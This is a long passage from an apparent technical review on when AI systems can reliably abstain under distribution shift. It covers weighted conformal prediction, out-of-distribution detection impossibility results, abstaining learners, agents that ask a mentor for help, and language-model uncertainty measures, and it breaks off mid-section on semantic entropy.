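Weighted conformal prediction, from the 2019 paper *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, is the method that can abstain. It weights each calibration case by how common such inputs are in the new conditions, divided by how common they were in the old ones. If elderly patients have gone from 10% to 30% of a clinic's patients, each elderly patient in the calibration set gets a weight of 3. The weighted calibration set then resembles the clinic's current patients, even though no new cases were added.

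Ordinary conformal prediction gives the new case and each calibration case an equal chance of holding any place in the ranking of scores. The weighted version makes those chances proportional to the weights. For a query *x* and calibration weights *w*₁ to *w*ₙ,

share of calibration case *i* = *w*ᵢ / (*w*₁ + … + *w*ₙ + *w*(*x*)).

The query's share is *w*(*x*) divided by the same total. To find the threshold, the method adds the shares of the calibration cases, starting from the lowest score, until the sum reaches 1 − α. The score at that point is the threshold. The query's own score is unknown, so the method treats it as infinite. If the query's share is greater than α, the calibration shares total less than 1 − α, so no finite score is high enough and the interval is infinite. Lawal and colleagues count this as an abstention.

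Suppose α is 0.05 and there are 99 calibration cases, each with a weight of 1. A query with a weight of 1 has 1/100, or 1%, of the total weight. The cases with the 95 lowest scores have 95%, so the threshold is the 95th lowest score, as in the ordinary method. A query with a weight of 10 has 10/109, or 9.2%, of the total weight. The 99 calibration cases together have only 90.8%, which is less than the required 95%, so the method abstains. The largest query weight that still gets a finite interval is about 5.2.

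The method can also abstain on familiar queries if too few calibration cases resemble them. Suppose nine of the 99 cases are typical of the new conditions and have a weight of 10 each, while the other 90 have a weight of 0.1 each. The total weight is still 99, but the nine cases account for 90 of it. The effective number of cases, commonly calculated as the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares, is about 11. A query like the nine has a share of 9.2%, so the method abstains. If only cases like the query counted, the method would need 19 of them to produce a finite interval, the same minimum as ordinary conformal prediction at a 95% target.

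In practice nobody knows the true weights, so Lawal and colleagues estimated them by training a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones. This requires a batch of inputs from the new conditions, but not their correct answers. The table shows how often the method abstained and its coverage on the cases it answered.

| Dataset | Abstained, soft shift | Coverage when answering, soft shift | Abstained, hard shift | Coverage when answering, hard shift |
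|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete strength | 26% | 95% | 97% | 67% |
| Heating of buildings | 54% | 94% | 100% | none answered |
| Power plant output | 0% | 97% | 95% | 93% |
| Resistance of yacht hulls | 76% | 90% | 100% | none answered |
| Ship's gas turbine | 0% | 94% | 100% | none answered |
| Jet engines, new fault | 1% | 96% | 37% | 97% |
| Air-quality sensor, winter | 0% | 97% | 68% | 95% |

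Under hard shift, the method abstained on 85% of cases on average, and on 98% across the five datasets that required extrapolation. Abstaining was far better than answering. On the heating data, for example, the same underlying model without weights gave an interval for every building, and 96% of those intervals were wrong.

Under soft shift, the method abstained on many cases that an engineer might reasonably expect it to answer, because the effective number of calibration cases was small, at 12 for the buildings and 7 for the yachts. Poor estimates of the weights did not cause the abstentions. On six datasets the researchers had created the shift themselves and so knew the exact weights, and the method abstained slightly more often with those than with estimated weights, on 28% of cases instead of 26%.

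The concrete data show that a system can abstain on almost everything and still be unreliable on the rest. In each run, the method answered only about eight of the 281 older specimens, and its intervals covered 67% of those it answered. This is a small number of cases, but the method should have abstained on all of them. No specimen in the training data was more than 28 days old, so the true weight of an older one is infinite. The classifier that estimates the weights always gives a finite number, and for a few specimens that number was low enough for the method to answer.

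### Changes that the inputs do not show

Weighted conformal prediction compares inputs, so it can't detect a conditional shift that leaves the inputs looking the same. The air-quality sensor estimates carbon monoxide from five electrical signals plus temperature and humidity. Almost all winter readings fell within the range of the earlier data on each input, but cold weather and sensor ageing had changed how much carbon monoxide a given set of signals indicated. If a winter reading looks like a common autumn reading, its weight is close to 1, and the method returns a finite interval based on the autumn relationship between signals and carbon monoxide.

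The intervals the method did give on the engine and air-quality data had good coverage, 97% and 95%. This coverage was not guaranteed, because reweighting old cases cannot correct a relation that has changed. Methods without weights did worse on the sensor. In one run, a Gaussian process covered 69% to 74% of readings each month from December to March, and a tree-based conformal method covered 86% to 93%. Both had covered at least 93% of held-back readings from before December, so testing on those earlier readings would have given no warning.

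### A second hospital

When a medical AI system moves to another hospital, its inputs and the relation between input and answer can both change. Mehrtens and colleagues changed only the proportion of tumours in their test on tissue images. Eniolade (2026), in *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction*, tested a much larger change, from a hospital in Vellore, India, to one in Boston. He trained five models to detect chronic kidney disease with records from 400 Vellore patients. With a 90% target and 60 calibration patients, coverage ranged from 80% to 98% on 61 other Vellore patients and from 21% to 25% on 97 Boston patients.

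A system that answered only when the prediction set contained a single diagnosis would still have made many errors. Four of the five models gave a single diagnosis for 80% to 100% of the Boston patients, and Eniolade's figures imply that about three quarters of those diagnoses were wrong. The fifth returned an empty set for about half of the patients, which a developer could treat as abstention, but it misdiagnosed about half of the rest. One of the four gave every patient a single diagnosis, and its coverage was 23.7%, the same as if it had diagnosed everyone with kidney disease, because 23.7% of the patients had it.

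These figures do not estimate how such a system would perform in a real hospital. The Boston records are a small public sample for testing software, and only 23 of the 97 patients (24%) had kidney disease, compared with 62.5% in the Indian data. Seven of the 24 inputs were missing from the Boston records, so Eniolade filled them with typical values from the Indian data. The Indian data were also unusually easy, since all five models ranked every test patient with the disease above every one without it. The comparison is useful as a stress test, which is how Eniolade presents it. The prediction sets mostly gave a single, confident diagnosis, even though a simple check for missing inputs would have rejected every Boston patient.

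### Storms stronger than any in the training data

Weather forecasters judge how far to trust a forecast partly by running it many times from slightly different starting conditions. If the runs disagree, the forecast is uncertain. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when a storm is stronger than any in the model's training data. They retrained FourCastNet, an AI weather model, on records from 1979 to 2015, leaving out the quarter of the data that contained major tropical cyclones (roughly Category 3 and above). They then used it to forecast 20 storms of about Category 5. For comparison, they trained one version on all the data and another with a quarter of the data removed at random but every major cyclone kept.

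Sun and colleagues' clearest example is Hurricane Lee in 2023. Storms with lower central pressure are stronger, and the threshold for Category 5 in these data is 970 hectopascals. They ran 255 forecasts with each version, using five separately trained models and 51 starting conditions. Almost all the forecasts from the two versions trained on major cyclones fell below 970. Every forecast from the version trained without them stayed above 980, which corresponds to a moderate Category 3 storm. Because these wrong forecasts agreed with one another, the model was "giving no signal that its forecast is inaccurate", as Sun and colleagues put it. The chemist's five curves agreed in the same way in the gap between 4 and 7.

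The usual tests would not have revealed the problem either. The version trained without major cyclones was about as good as the others at forecasting ordinary weather, weaker cyclones and the tracks of the strong ones. Checking the inputs could have helped with some forecasts. When a forecast started a day after a storm had become a major cyclone, the pressure at its centre was already lower than any tropical value in the training data, which software could flag. But when a forecast started a day before the storm became a major cyclone, the storm still looked like many in the training data, and conditions became unfamiliar only during the period being forecast.

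The model did better when its training data included strong storms from another ocean. Versions trained without major cyclones from just one basin, either the North Atlantic or the Western Pacific, could forecast some of the Category 5 storms in that basin. So whether an event is new to a model depends on whether the training data contain events that work the same way, wherever they happened.

This may help explain why more recent results look better. *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) compared a leading physics-based system with four AI models that forecast a range of outcomes. The AI models were better at forecasting temperatures that broke local records in 2022 at nearly every lead time, and for heat their advantage grew as the margin over the old record increased. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking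 heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that such models missed fewer heat records and gave better-calibrated probabilities for extremes. But a record for one place in one month may be ordinary weather somewhere else, whereas Sun and colleagues had removed major cyclones worldwide from the training data.

Van Velthoven and colleagues also argue that earlier tests were unfair to AI models that give a single forecast. Even an ideal forecast of the average outcome will look too low if researchers check it only on events that turned out to be extreme. This is a good objection to comparisons between AI and physics-based models, but it does not explain the result for Hurricane Lee, because the versions of FourCastNet trained on major cyclones were built in the same way and their forecasts reached Category 5.

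Newer models also forecast cyclones better, though they still have trouble with intensity. In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) tested three newer models on 178 cyclones. The best one predicted location better than the physics-based system for about 90% of the 2025 storms the researchers could score, but it underestimated peak winds, and its range of forecasts did not reliably match the true uncertainty. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* describes a model trained on general weather data and a dedicated cyclone database. It predicts intensity better than specialised regional models do, and forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center use it. Its developers made progress by adding data about rare events, which is not possible for a kind of event that nobody has recorded.

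### Recalibrating with fresh labels

The simplest remedy is to collect labelled cases from the new conditions and calibrate again. If later cases are like the new calibration set, all the original method's guarantees apply, and so do its minimum sample sizes.

*SHIFT-JEV* (Saeed, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) studies abstention in small language models that choose from a fixed list of options, such as topics for customers' messages. The system keeps a separate threshold for each kind of input it has labelled cases for, and uses fixed-sequence testing to certify a limit on selective risk with 90% confidence. Inputs that resemble none of these kinds get the strictest threshold available. The researchers say the guarantee covers only the known kinds, so for unfamiliar ones they counted how often the system exceeded the limit.

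With a limit of 10%, the researchers tested each of two models 27 times, on nine kinds of shift across three training runs. The smaller model went over the limit in 4 tests and the larger in 6. With an ordinary threshold on the top probability, the smaller model went over in 15 tests and the larger in 5. The answer rates on shifted inputs were 33% for the smaller model and 60% for the larger. With a limit of 5%, the system abstained on almost every input because there were too few labelled cases to certify a threshold. Applying the stricter of two certified thresholds to every input reduced the failures at the 10% limit to 3 for the smaller model and 2 for the larger. The researchers found this rule only after seeing the results, so it needs a separate test.

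They then retrained the models on new kinds of input and certified new thresholds on 160 labelled cases of each kind. This worked well for requests to a digital assistant, half of which fitted none of the specific options. The models answered 45% and 67% of these requests, with error rates of 4.5% and 3.5%. They abstained on every message from bank customers. On financial news, the smaller model answered 5 of 400 items and got 2 wrong, while the larger answered 22 of 300 and got 6 wrong. Certifying a 10% error limit with 90% confidence requires at least 22 answers without an error, so 160 cases could hardly have supported a threshold that lets through such a small share. The system had probably misclassified these items as another kind of input and used the wrong threshold, so separate thresholds are safe only if the system can identify which one applies.

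### Using new inputs without labels

New inputs usually arrive long before anyone knows the right answers. The inputs alone are enough to estimate the weights in weighted conformal prediction, and they can also show that conditions have changed. Saeed and colleagues simulated streams of inputs that changed partway through. Several detectors flagged a change of subject in nearly every stream, often within about a dozen items. When only the proportions of the categories changed, detectors based on confidence or on the model's internal features almost never flagged it, because each item still looked normal. A test that compared the mix of recent predictions with the usual mix detected 95% to 99% of the most severe changes, after about 36 items.

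Switching to a stricter threshold after an alarm did not make the system's later answers safe. On exam questions from many subjects, the switch reduced the share of streams with a selective risk above 10% from 98% to 44% for the smaller model, but only from 100% to 84% for the larger one. The remaining errors were confident ones, which a stricter threshold on estimated risk does not remove.

Another approach is to use the model's own predictions on the new inputs as if they were the right answers, and calibrate on those. Siahkali, Verma and Gupta (2026), in *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift*, analysed this method. Its obvious weakness is that the label a model predicts is always the one that seems to fit best, so the scores are too low and the prediction sets too small. They prove that coverage is still at least

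1 − α − (loss on the old data) − (sensitivity × size of the shift).

The loss measures how often the classifier was wrong or only narrowly right on old labelled cases. The last term is the sensitivity of its scores to changes in the input, multiplied by the distance the inputs have moved. With a target of 80%, a loss of 0.05 and a last term of 0.10, the guarantee is 65%. The proof assumes that class proportions have not changed and that the inputs in each class have moved by a limited amount. Unlike weighted conformal prediction, it allows the relation between input and answer to change, but a user without labels can't confirm that the change is within the limit.

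Siahkali and colleagues improve on this by giving random labels to the inputs the model is least sure about, which raises the scores and makes the prediction sets larger. On moderately distorted pictures of handwritten digits, again with an 80% target, coverage rose from 37% with the old calibration to 76%. On the most distorted digits, it rose from 24% to 53%, still far below the target. On heavily distorted photographs in ten classes, it rose from 30% to 78%, but the average set contained almost five of the ten labels. A system that answers only when one label remains would therefore abstain on many of these photographs. Calibrating with true labels produced sets just as large, so these abstentions were justified.

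### Learning from feedback

Some systems learn the right answer soon after each prediction. Lawal and colleagues suggest that adaptive conformal inference, which Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès introduced in 2021, would suit the air-quality sensor. It adjusts the tolerated miss rate after every outcome:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − missₜ).

Here αₜ is the current target miss rate, α is the long-run miss rate the user wants, missₜ is 1 if the last interval missed the true value and 0 otherwise, and γ sets the step size. With α = 0.05 and γ = 0.01, a miss lowers αₜ by 0.0095, which widens the next interval, and a hit raises it by 0.0005. Nineteen hits cancel one miss, so αₜ settles only when about 5% of the intervals miss.

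This rule needs no assumption about how the data change, so it works even under conditional shift. Starting from αₜ = 0.05, the average miss rate after *T* outcomes is within 0.96/(0.01*T*) of the target, which is 5 percentage points for *T* = 1,920 and 1 point for *T* = 9,600. The sensor produces a reading every hour, so 1,920 outcomes would take 80 days, most of the winter. This is a worst case, and the method would probably adapt sooner. However, Lawal and colleagues say it is still unknown how many labels the method would need on engineering data. The labels would also have to come from the expensive reference instrument that the cheap sensor is meant to replace.

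Larger steps adapt faster but make the method erratic. With γ = 0.1, a single miss lowers αₜ from 0.05 to −0.045. The interval is infinite whenever αₜ is zero or less, so the method then abstains on at least the next ten cases, whatever they are. Each of these abstentions counts as a hit, which moves the method back towards answering even if nothing has improved. As with split conformal prediction, the guarantee does not limit the error rate among the cases the system answers.

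## Can abstention be guaranteed in situations never seen before?

Recalibrating on fresh labels and learning from feedback both need past cases, and some situations have none, such as a disease that no hospital has recorded. A guarantee for such a situation has to rest on assumptions made in advance, and theorists have worked out fairly precisely which assumptions are enough.

### Why no detector works everywhere

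*Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2022) proves that no method can, in general, learn from familiar cases alone to detect the unfamiliar ones on which a system should abstain. After training, the detector faces a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar cases. Detection counts as learnable if some method's error rate approaches that of the best available detector as training data accumulate, at a rate that holds whatever the two kinds of case look like.

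Two imaginary hospitals show the difficulty. They have the same ordinary patients, so their training data are alike. Both will also receive patients with a new disease whose test results look exactly like ordinary ones. Patients with the disease will make up 10% of future patients at the first hospital and 90% at the second. The best detector of the disease for the first hospital flags nobody, the best for the second flags everybody, and each is wrong 10% of the time. But data from ordinary patients don't show which hospital a method will be used in. If the method flags a share *r* of patients, its error rate is 10% + 80% × *r* at the first hospital and 90% − 80% × *r* at the second. These add up to 100%, so at one of the hospitals it is wrong at least half the time, however many patients it trained on.

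Overlap between familiar and unfamiliar cases causes the failure here, but detection can also fail without it. Suppose that in one world, chemicals between 4 and 7 are ordinary products that the chemist's sample of 80 missed, and that in another they are foreign. The same 80 chemicals could come from either world, so any method treats a chemical at 5.5 the same way in both and is wrong in one. A larger sample might settle this case, but any finite sample leaves other gaps. Fang and colleagues proved that, even without overlap, detection is unlearnable for most standard families of detectors, including those built from ordinary neural networks, unless the number of possible inputs is finite.

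*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) removed the restriction to particular families. If a share α of future cases is unfamiliar, no method can keep its error rate below α(1 − α) in every world where familiar and unfamiliar cases don't overlap, even though a perfect detector exists in each. For α = 10%, that limit is 9%, compared with a 10% error rate for a detector that never flags anything.

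### Assumptions that make detection possible

Garov and Chaudhuri also worked out what a developer would need to know about the unfamiliar cases. The simplest assumption is a minimum distance. If the chemist knew that every foreign chemical differs from every ordinary one by more than 1 in *x*, the method would accept anything within 1 of a training chemical. It would accept chemicals up to 5 and from 6 upwards, and flag the one at 5.5. It would never accept a foreign chemical, and it would flag fewer ordinary ones as the data grew. To calculate in advance how much data is enough, the chemist would also need to know a limit on how widely the ordinary chemicals are spread. If the chemist wrongly believed the minimum distance to be 2, the method would accept every chemical in the gap.

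It also works to assume that the frequency of either ordinary or foreign chemicals changes with *x* no faster than a known rate, because then few chemicals of that kind can lie right next to the other kind. Another option is to assume that ordinary chemicals form a single region with no gaps or dents and do not cluster at its edge. Anything between two ordinary chemicals is then ordinary, so the chemist would accept everything from 4 to 7.

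The data on the 80 chemicals can't show which of these assumptions is true, and the assumptions lead to different answers for the chemical at 5.5. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical detectors may do well on benchmarks because the benchmark data happen to have convenient properties of this kind. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) extended the impossibility results to detectors that only rank cases by how familiar they look, and concluded that nobody should expect one detector to work everywhere.

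### Answering only when every remaining rule agrees

But an abstaining system only has to avoid wrong answers, not detect unfamiliar cases, and it can sometimes deduce the right answer to a query unlike any it has seen. Suppose a bill is the sum of fixed charges for three services. One customer bought all three for $3, and another bought only the first for $1. The second and third together must then cost $2, although nobody has bought that combination. The price of the third alone is still unknown.

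*Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) builds a theory of learning on this idea. The learner starts with a list of candidate rules, one of which is true, and an adversary chooses the queries. For each query, the learner either answers or says "I don't know", and after each "I don't know" it learns the correct answer. It must have a high probability of never giving a wrong answer, and it may abstain only a limited number of times.

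For a finite list of rules and answers without noise, the method is simple. The learner answers if all the remaining rules give the same answer. Otherwise it abstains, learns the truth and crosses out every rule that got it wrong. Suppose there are four candidate rules for dosing a drug:

- Rule A gives everyone a full dose.
- Rule B halves the dose for patients with kidney disease.
- Rule C halves it for patients over 70.
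- Rule D halves it for patients with either.

Rule D is true, but the system doesn't know this.

| Patient | What the remaining rules recommend | System's response | Correct dose | Rules left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40, healthy kidneys | all: full | full dose | full | A, B, C, D |
| 80, kidney disease | A: full; B, C, D: half | "I don't know" | half | B, C, D |
| 50, kidney disease | C: full; B, D: half | "I don't know" | half | B, D |
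| 75, healthy kidneys | B: full; D: half | "I don't know" | half | D |

From then on the system answers every query. It can abstain at most three times. Each abstention means that at least two remaining rules disagree, so learning the correct dose eliminates at least one, and the true rule is never eliminated, so at most three can be. The answers are always right because the system answers only when all the remaining rules agree, and the true rule is among them. The system would have abstained fewer times if the 50-year-old had come first, because her dose would have eliminated A and C together.

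The number of abstentions can be far larger in realistic problems. If a drug is safe only when every condition in an unknown subset of 40 yes-or-no conditions holds, a learner that may guess "unsafe" when in doubt makes at most 41 mistakes, but one that may never be wrong can need on the order of 2²⁰ abstentions (about a million). Noise also increases the number of abstentions. To learn a single probability to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence, the method that Li, Littman and Walsh describe abstains 738 times.

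Suppose that patients with a certain liver disease need a quarter dose. None of the four rules mentions the liver. After three abstentions only rule D is left, so the system gives the next liver patient a full or half dose instead of abstaining. It won't discover the mistake, because it learns the correct dose only when it abstains. The chemist's five curves likewise failed at 5.5 because they all agreed and none of them was correct.

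### When the system sees the new cases in advance

A laboratory often has a batch of new cases before it needs any answers. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, showed that such unlabelled cases are enough for a guarantee, even if an adversary picks them. In their example, a system for reading lung scans that was trained before 2019 may miss the signs of COVID. Each new scan may look normal by itself, but many similar scans arriving together are suspicious.

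Their algorithm, Rejectron, starts with labelled training cases, unlabelled new cases, a family of candidate rules and a tolerance ε.

1. Train a rule on the labelled cases.
2. Search the family for another rule that gives the same answers on all the training cases but different answers on more than a share ε of the new cases, counting only those not yet withheld.
3. If there is one, abstain wherever the two rules disagree, and search again.
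4. If there is none, answer the remaining cases with the trained rule.

Suppose the chemist's 80 chemicals split cleanly at 2, and the family contains every rule under which chemicals are toxic in at most two ranges of *x*. The trained rule calls everything above 2 toxic. A batch of 1,000 new chemicals arrives, all between 0 and 10, with 200 in the gap. Another rule, under which chemicals are toxic from 2 to 4 and from 7 upwards, fits the 80 equally well but disagrees with the trained rule on 20% of the batch. This is above the tolerance of 5%, so the system abstains throughout the gap. If only 30 of the new chemicals were in the gap, the disagreement would be about 3% and the system would answer. Even if all 30 answers were wrong, they would make up only 3% of the batch.

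The proof relies on the true rule being in the family. If the trained rule were wrong on more than a fraction ε of the answered cases, the true rule would disagree with it on those cases while matching it on the training data, so the search would have found this disagreement and continued. The search ends after at most 1/ε rounds because each round withholds more than a fraction ε of the batch. The algorithm never abstains on a training case, so it rarely abstains on new cases of the same kind.

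The theorem limits abstentions only on cases like the training data. It could not limit them on the new cases, because if all of those were unlike the training data, the system might have to abstain on every one. The limit on errors applies to wrong answers as a share of all new cases, as in conformal risk control, so selective risk, the share of given answers that are wrong, can be much higher.

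The guarantee also takes a lot of data. For the chemist's two-range family, the published formula requires about 165,000 labelled chemicals and as many unlabelled ones to limit wrong answers to 10% of new cases and abstentions to 5% of familiar ones, with 95% confidence. The formula's constants are probably larger than necessary, but Goldwasser and colleagues prove that for some families the limits can't shrink faster than 1/√*n*, where *n* is the number of labelled cases, so halving them takes about four times the data. When new cases are like the old ones and some rule in the family is exactly right, ordinary learning needs only about twice the data to halve its error limit.

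### Rejecting a whole batch

Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2023), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, let the learner reject the entire batch. The learner must meet two conditions, each with high probability: if it accepts the batch, its error rate on the distribution the batch came from is at most ε, and if that distribution is the same as that of the training inputs, it accepts. The learner answers every case in an accepted batch, so it can't achieve a low overall error rate by answering few cases while its selective risk stays high.

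One of their methods compares statistics of the training inputs and the new inputs, such as averages, variances and the averages of products of several measurements. If any differ too much, the learner rejects the new batch. Otherwise it fits a polynomial to the training data and uses the polynomial's sign, positive or negative, as the answer. The squared difference between two polynomials is also a polynomial, so its average depends only on these statistics. If the statistics match, two polynomials that are close on the training inputs are therefore also close on the new ones. The true rule can be something other than a polynomial, as long as polynomials approximate it well from above and below.

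Another method checks whether many new cases fall where the training data do not determine the answer. If the chemist's data place the toxicity cut-off between 1.9 and 2.1, the learner rejects a batch with many chemicals in that range. A batch full of chemicals at 5.5 would pass, because every rule with a single cut-off in that range classifies them as toxic.

These methods run in a reasonable time for several families of rules if the training inputs follow a convenient distribution, such as a bell curve. The earlier approach, Rejectron, can be very slow for large families because it relies on a subroutine that finds the rule with the fewest errors. However, the second condition protects a batch from rejection only if it has exactly the training distribution, so a learner could reject every batch that differed at all, however harmlessly, and still satisfy the definition.

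### Errors that cannot be undone

All these guarantees allow some errors, or some chance of one. Even a small chance of error may be too high if one error can kill a patient or wreck a vehicle, because small risks add up. A system that avoids catastrophe with 99.9% probability at each step has a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 steps without one.

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies an agent that, at each step, either acts or asks a mentor what to do. The agent never observes how risky its own actions were. The aim is for its overall chance of avoiding catastrophe to approach the mentor's, while the share of steps on which it asks falls towards zero. The paper assumes that the mentor's action in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one, with safety falling by at most *L* times the distance between the two.

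Even with this assumption, an agent that asks for help on a vanishing share of steps is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case. The proof divides the situations into many sections, each with its own right action, so that advice about one section doesn't help in any other. Suppose *L* = 1 and there are 10,000 sections, a million steps and 1,000 questions. The agent gets advice on at most 1,000 sections and has to guess in the other 9,000, so it acts wrongly on about 450,000 steps. Each wrong action has at most a 1 in 20,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, and the average chance is 1 in 40,000. Over all the steps, however, the agent has only about a 1 in 77,000 chance of avoiding catastrophe, although the mentor would have been perfectly safe.

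The positive result also assumes that the mentor follows a fixed policy from a known family simple enough to learn by ordinary methods. The agent keeps a weight for each candidate policy. It occasionally asks the mentor at random and lowers the weights of policies that disagree with the answer. At other steps, it picks a policy according to the weights and takes the recommended action only if the mentor took the same action in a similar past situation. Otherwise, it asks. The weights keep mistakes rare, and the similarity check limits the harm from each one. Plaut, Zhu and Russell prove that, as the number of steps grows, the gap between the agent's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe and the mentor's goes to zero, as does the share of steps at which the agent asks.

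The theorem's upper limit on how many questions the agent asks depends on the number of measurements that describe a situation. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the limit over a million steps is about 100,000 questions with one measurement and 720,000 with ten. A real agent might ask less often. But a patient's record has far more than ten measurements, and for such a record the theorem allows the agent to ask at almost every step for a very long time.

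In this model, the agent isn't penalized for how its actions affect which situations come next. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) removed that restriction. The agent can get permanently stuck in a bad state, but its average performance still approaches the mentor's, while the share of steps on which it asks for help approaches zero. The 2024 paper had posed this as an open problem.

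### Pessimism as a reason to ask

In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen and Hutter (2020) instead designed an agent that assumes the worst. The agent assigns probabilities to many world-models, each of which predicts the observations and reward that follow each action. It selects models from most to least probable until their combined probability exceeds a chosen threshold β, such as 95%, then picks the plan with the highest worst-case value across those models. It tends to hand control to the mentor when the mentor seems likely to do much better than this plan, and always does so when every plan has a worst-case value of zero.

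The safety theorem covers any event that has never happened, provided a program could recognise the event within set limits of time and memory. The designers don't have to anticipate it. The proof again compares two worlds that look the same so far. For any such event, the agent's list of world-models includes a twin of the true one that makes the same predictions until the event happens and then predicts zero reward forever. Observations made before the event can't distinguish the two models, so the ratio of their probabilities stays the same until then. If β is high enough, the agent always considers the twin. The worst-case value of causing the event is then zero, so the agent does something else or asks. The same ignorance about unprecedented events that made detection impossible for Fang and colleagues therefore keeps this agent from causing one.

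The probability that the agent ever causes the event for the first time is at most

(1 − β) / (*c* × *w*),

where *w* is the initial probability of the true model and *c* is the ratio of the twin's probability to the true model's. If *w* is 1% and *c* is 0.1%, keeping this risk below 5% takes a β of at least 99.99995%. Letting the mentor act alone for a while first can raise *w* and reduce the pessimism needed. The agent also avoids unprecedented events that would be good, such as the first use of a better treatment, unless the mentor brings them about.

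Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and that its probability of asking goes to zero, but they give no rate for either. The agent is also an idealisation, because tracking so many world-models takes an impractical amount of computation.

### How the assumptions compare with practice

Most of these results assume that the truth is among the hypotheses considered. A developer can make this more plausible by considering more hypotheses, but then the guarantee allows more abstentions or requires more data. A list of four rules allows up to three abstentions, and a list of a million allows up to 999,999. The chemist's two-range family leads to abstention at 5.5, where a single cut-off would not, but it needs more data. Cohen and Hutter can include every world-model that a computer could run, which makes the assumption harmless, but no one could build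 the resulting agent.

Near misses can also be expensive. If the best rule in the family is wrong on a share η of both old and new cases, Goldwasser and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee errors and abstentions below the order of √η. An η of 1% gives about 10%. Two other lines of work deal with families that don't contain the truth. *Online Learning with Abstention* (2017) replaces the ban on wrong answers with a cost for each error and each abstention, and compares the learner with the best choice available to it. In *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026), the limit on wrong answers is

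λ_test + *R* × (λ_train + training error) + ε.

λ_train and λ_test are the error rates of any one rule in the family on old and new cases, the training error is that of the rule the system learned, and *R* is greater than 1. If *R* is 3 and each of the three error rates is 1%, the limit is 7% plus ε. The result requires that polynomials closely approximate the reference rule on the training inputs. Nobody can measure λ_test, because the new cases have no labels.

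The labels may be less of an obstacle if the system can request some before the new cases arrive. *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) gives an efficient method for rules with a flat boundary. It requires no assumptions about the old or new inputs, but the learner must be able to choose which familiar inputs to have labelled. A chemist could do this by ordering laboratory tests, but doctors can't choose a patient's combination of age, genes and disease.

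The guarantees of Goldwasser and colleagues also require the relation between input and answer to stay the same, so they don't cover conditional shift. The relation stays the same in their example of US law on illegal images, because legality depends only on the image itself, though they note that the law could change. It changed for the air-quality sensor, because the same signals meant something different in winter. In testable learning, such a change can be certain to go unnoticed, because the second condition requires the learner to accept the batch if the inputs keep their old distribution, even when the right answers have changed. Klivans and colleagues show that no learner can then get its error below the order of λ, the smallest total of old and new error rates that any single rule in the family achieves.

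*Learning When to Stop* (2026) applies abstention to a system that imitates an expert and can stop partway through a task when the environment no longer responds to its actions as it did in training. It points out that any guarantee under arbitrary change must either assume something about the change or allow the system to decline to act. Stopping is safe for a robot arm in a warehouse but impossible for an aircraft in mid-air.

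The results for irreversible errors require less knowledge of the world, but they rely on a helper who must answer at once and as often as the agent asks. A pharmacist with a queue of referrals may not manage this. The helper must also know what to do in the new situation, and a patient with a disease that nobody has recorded is new to the pharmacist too. Plaut, Zhu and Russell measure their agent against its mentor, so if the mentor would eventually cause a catastrophe, the theorem does not rule out the agent causing one too. They suggest that if an application has no mentor who is almost always safe, it may be better not to use such a system there.

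## Does a language model's stated uncertainty match what it does not know?

An agent that can request help needs a way to determine when to do so. For a language model, this usually depends on how uncertain the model appears to be. Developers measure that uncertainty from four main sources: the probabilities the model assigns to words, the confidence it states, the disagreement among its answers to a repeated question, and its internal activity.

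### Four ways to read a model's uncertainty

A language model writes one token (a word or part of one) at a time and gives a probability to every token that could come next. If an answer has three tokens with probabilities of 60%, 95% and 90%, the probability of the whole answer is their product, 51%. Long answers score low even when each token is nearly certain, so many developers use the geometric mean instead, which is 80% here. But an average can hide a low probability on the one token that matters, such as the first digit of a dose. Both measures also count "vitamin K" and "it is vitamin K" as separate answers, so a model that could word a fact in several ways looks unsure of the fact.

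A developer can instead ask the model to state its confidence in words or as a percentage. This is possible even with commercial models that hide their token probabilities. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) objects that the percentage is only more generated text, and that the model has learned how people express confidence rather than how often its own answers are right.

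In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) asked a model whether its own answer was true and measured the probability it gave to the word "True", a method now often called self-verification. They also trained models to predict, before answering, whether they knew the answer. Both kinds of prediction were informative, but those made before answering were poorly calibrated on new kinds of questions.

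Developers can also sample several answers to the same question and check whether they agree, as Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues did. Farquhar and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models Using Semantic Entropy*, showed that this can detect some kinds of made-up answer if the comparison is between meanings. Suppose a developer asks five times which vitamin reverses the effect of warfarin and gets "Vitamin K", "It is vitamin K", "Vitamin K reverses it", "The answer is vitamin K" and "Vitamin B12". Another model groups the answers by meaning, putting two together if each implies the other. Four fifths of the answers are in one group and one fifth in the other, so in its simplest version

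semantic entropy = −(0.8 × log₂ 0.8 + 0.2 × log₂ 0.2) ≈ 0.72 bits.

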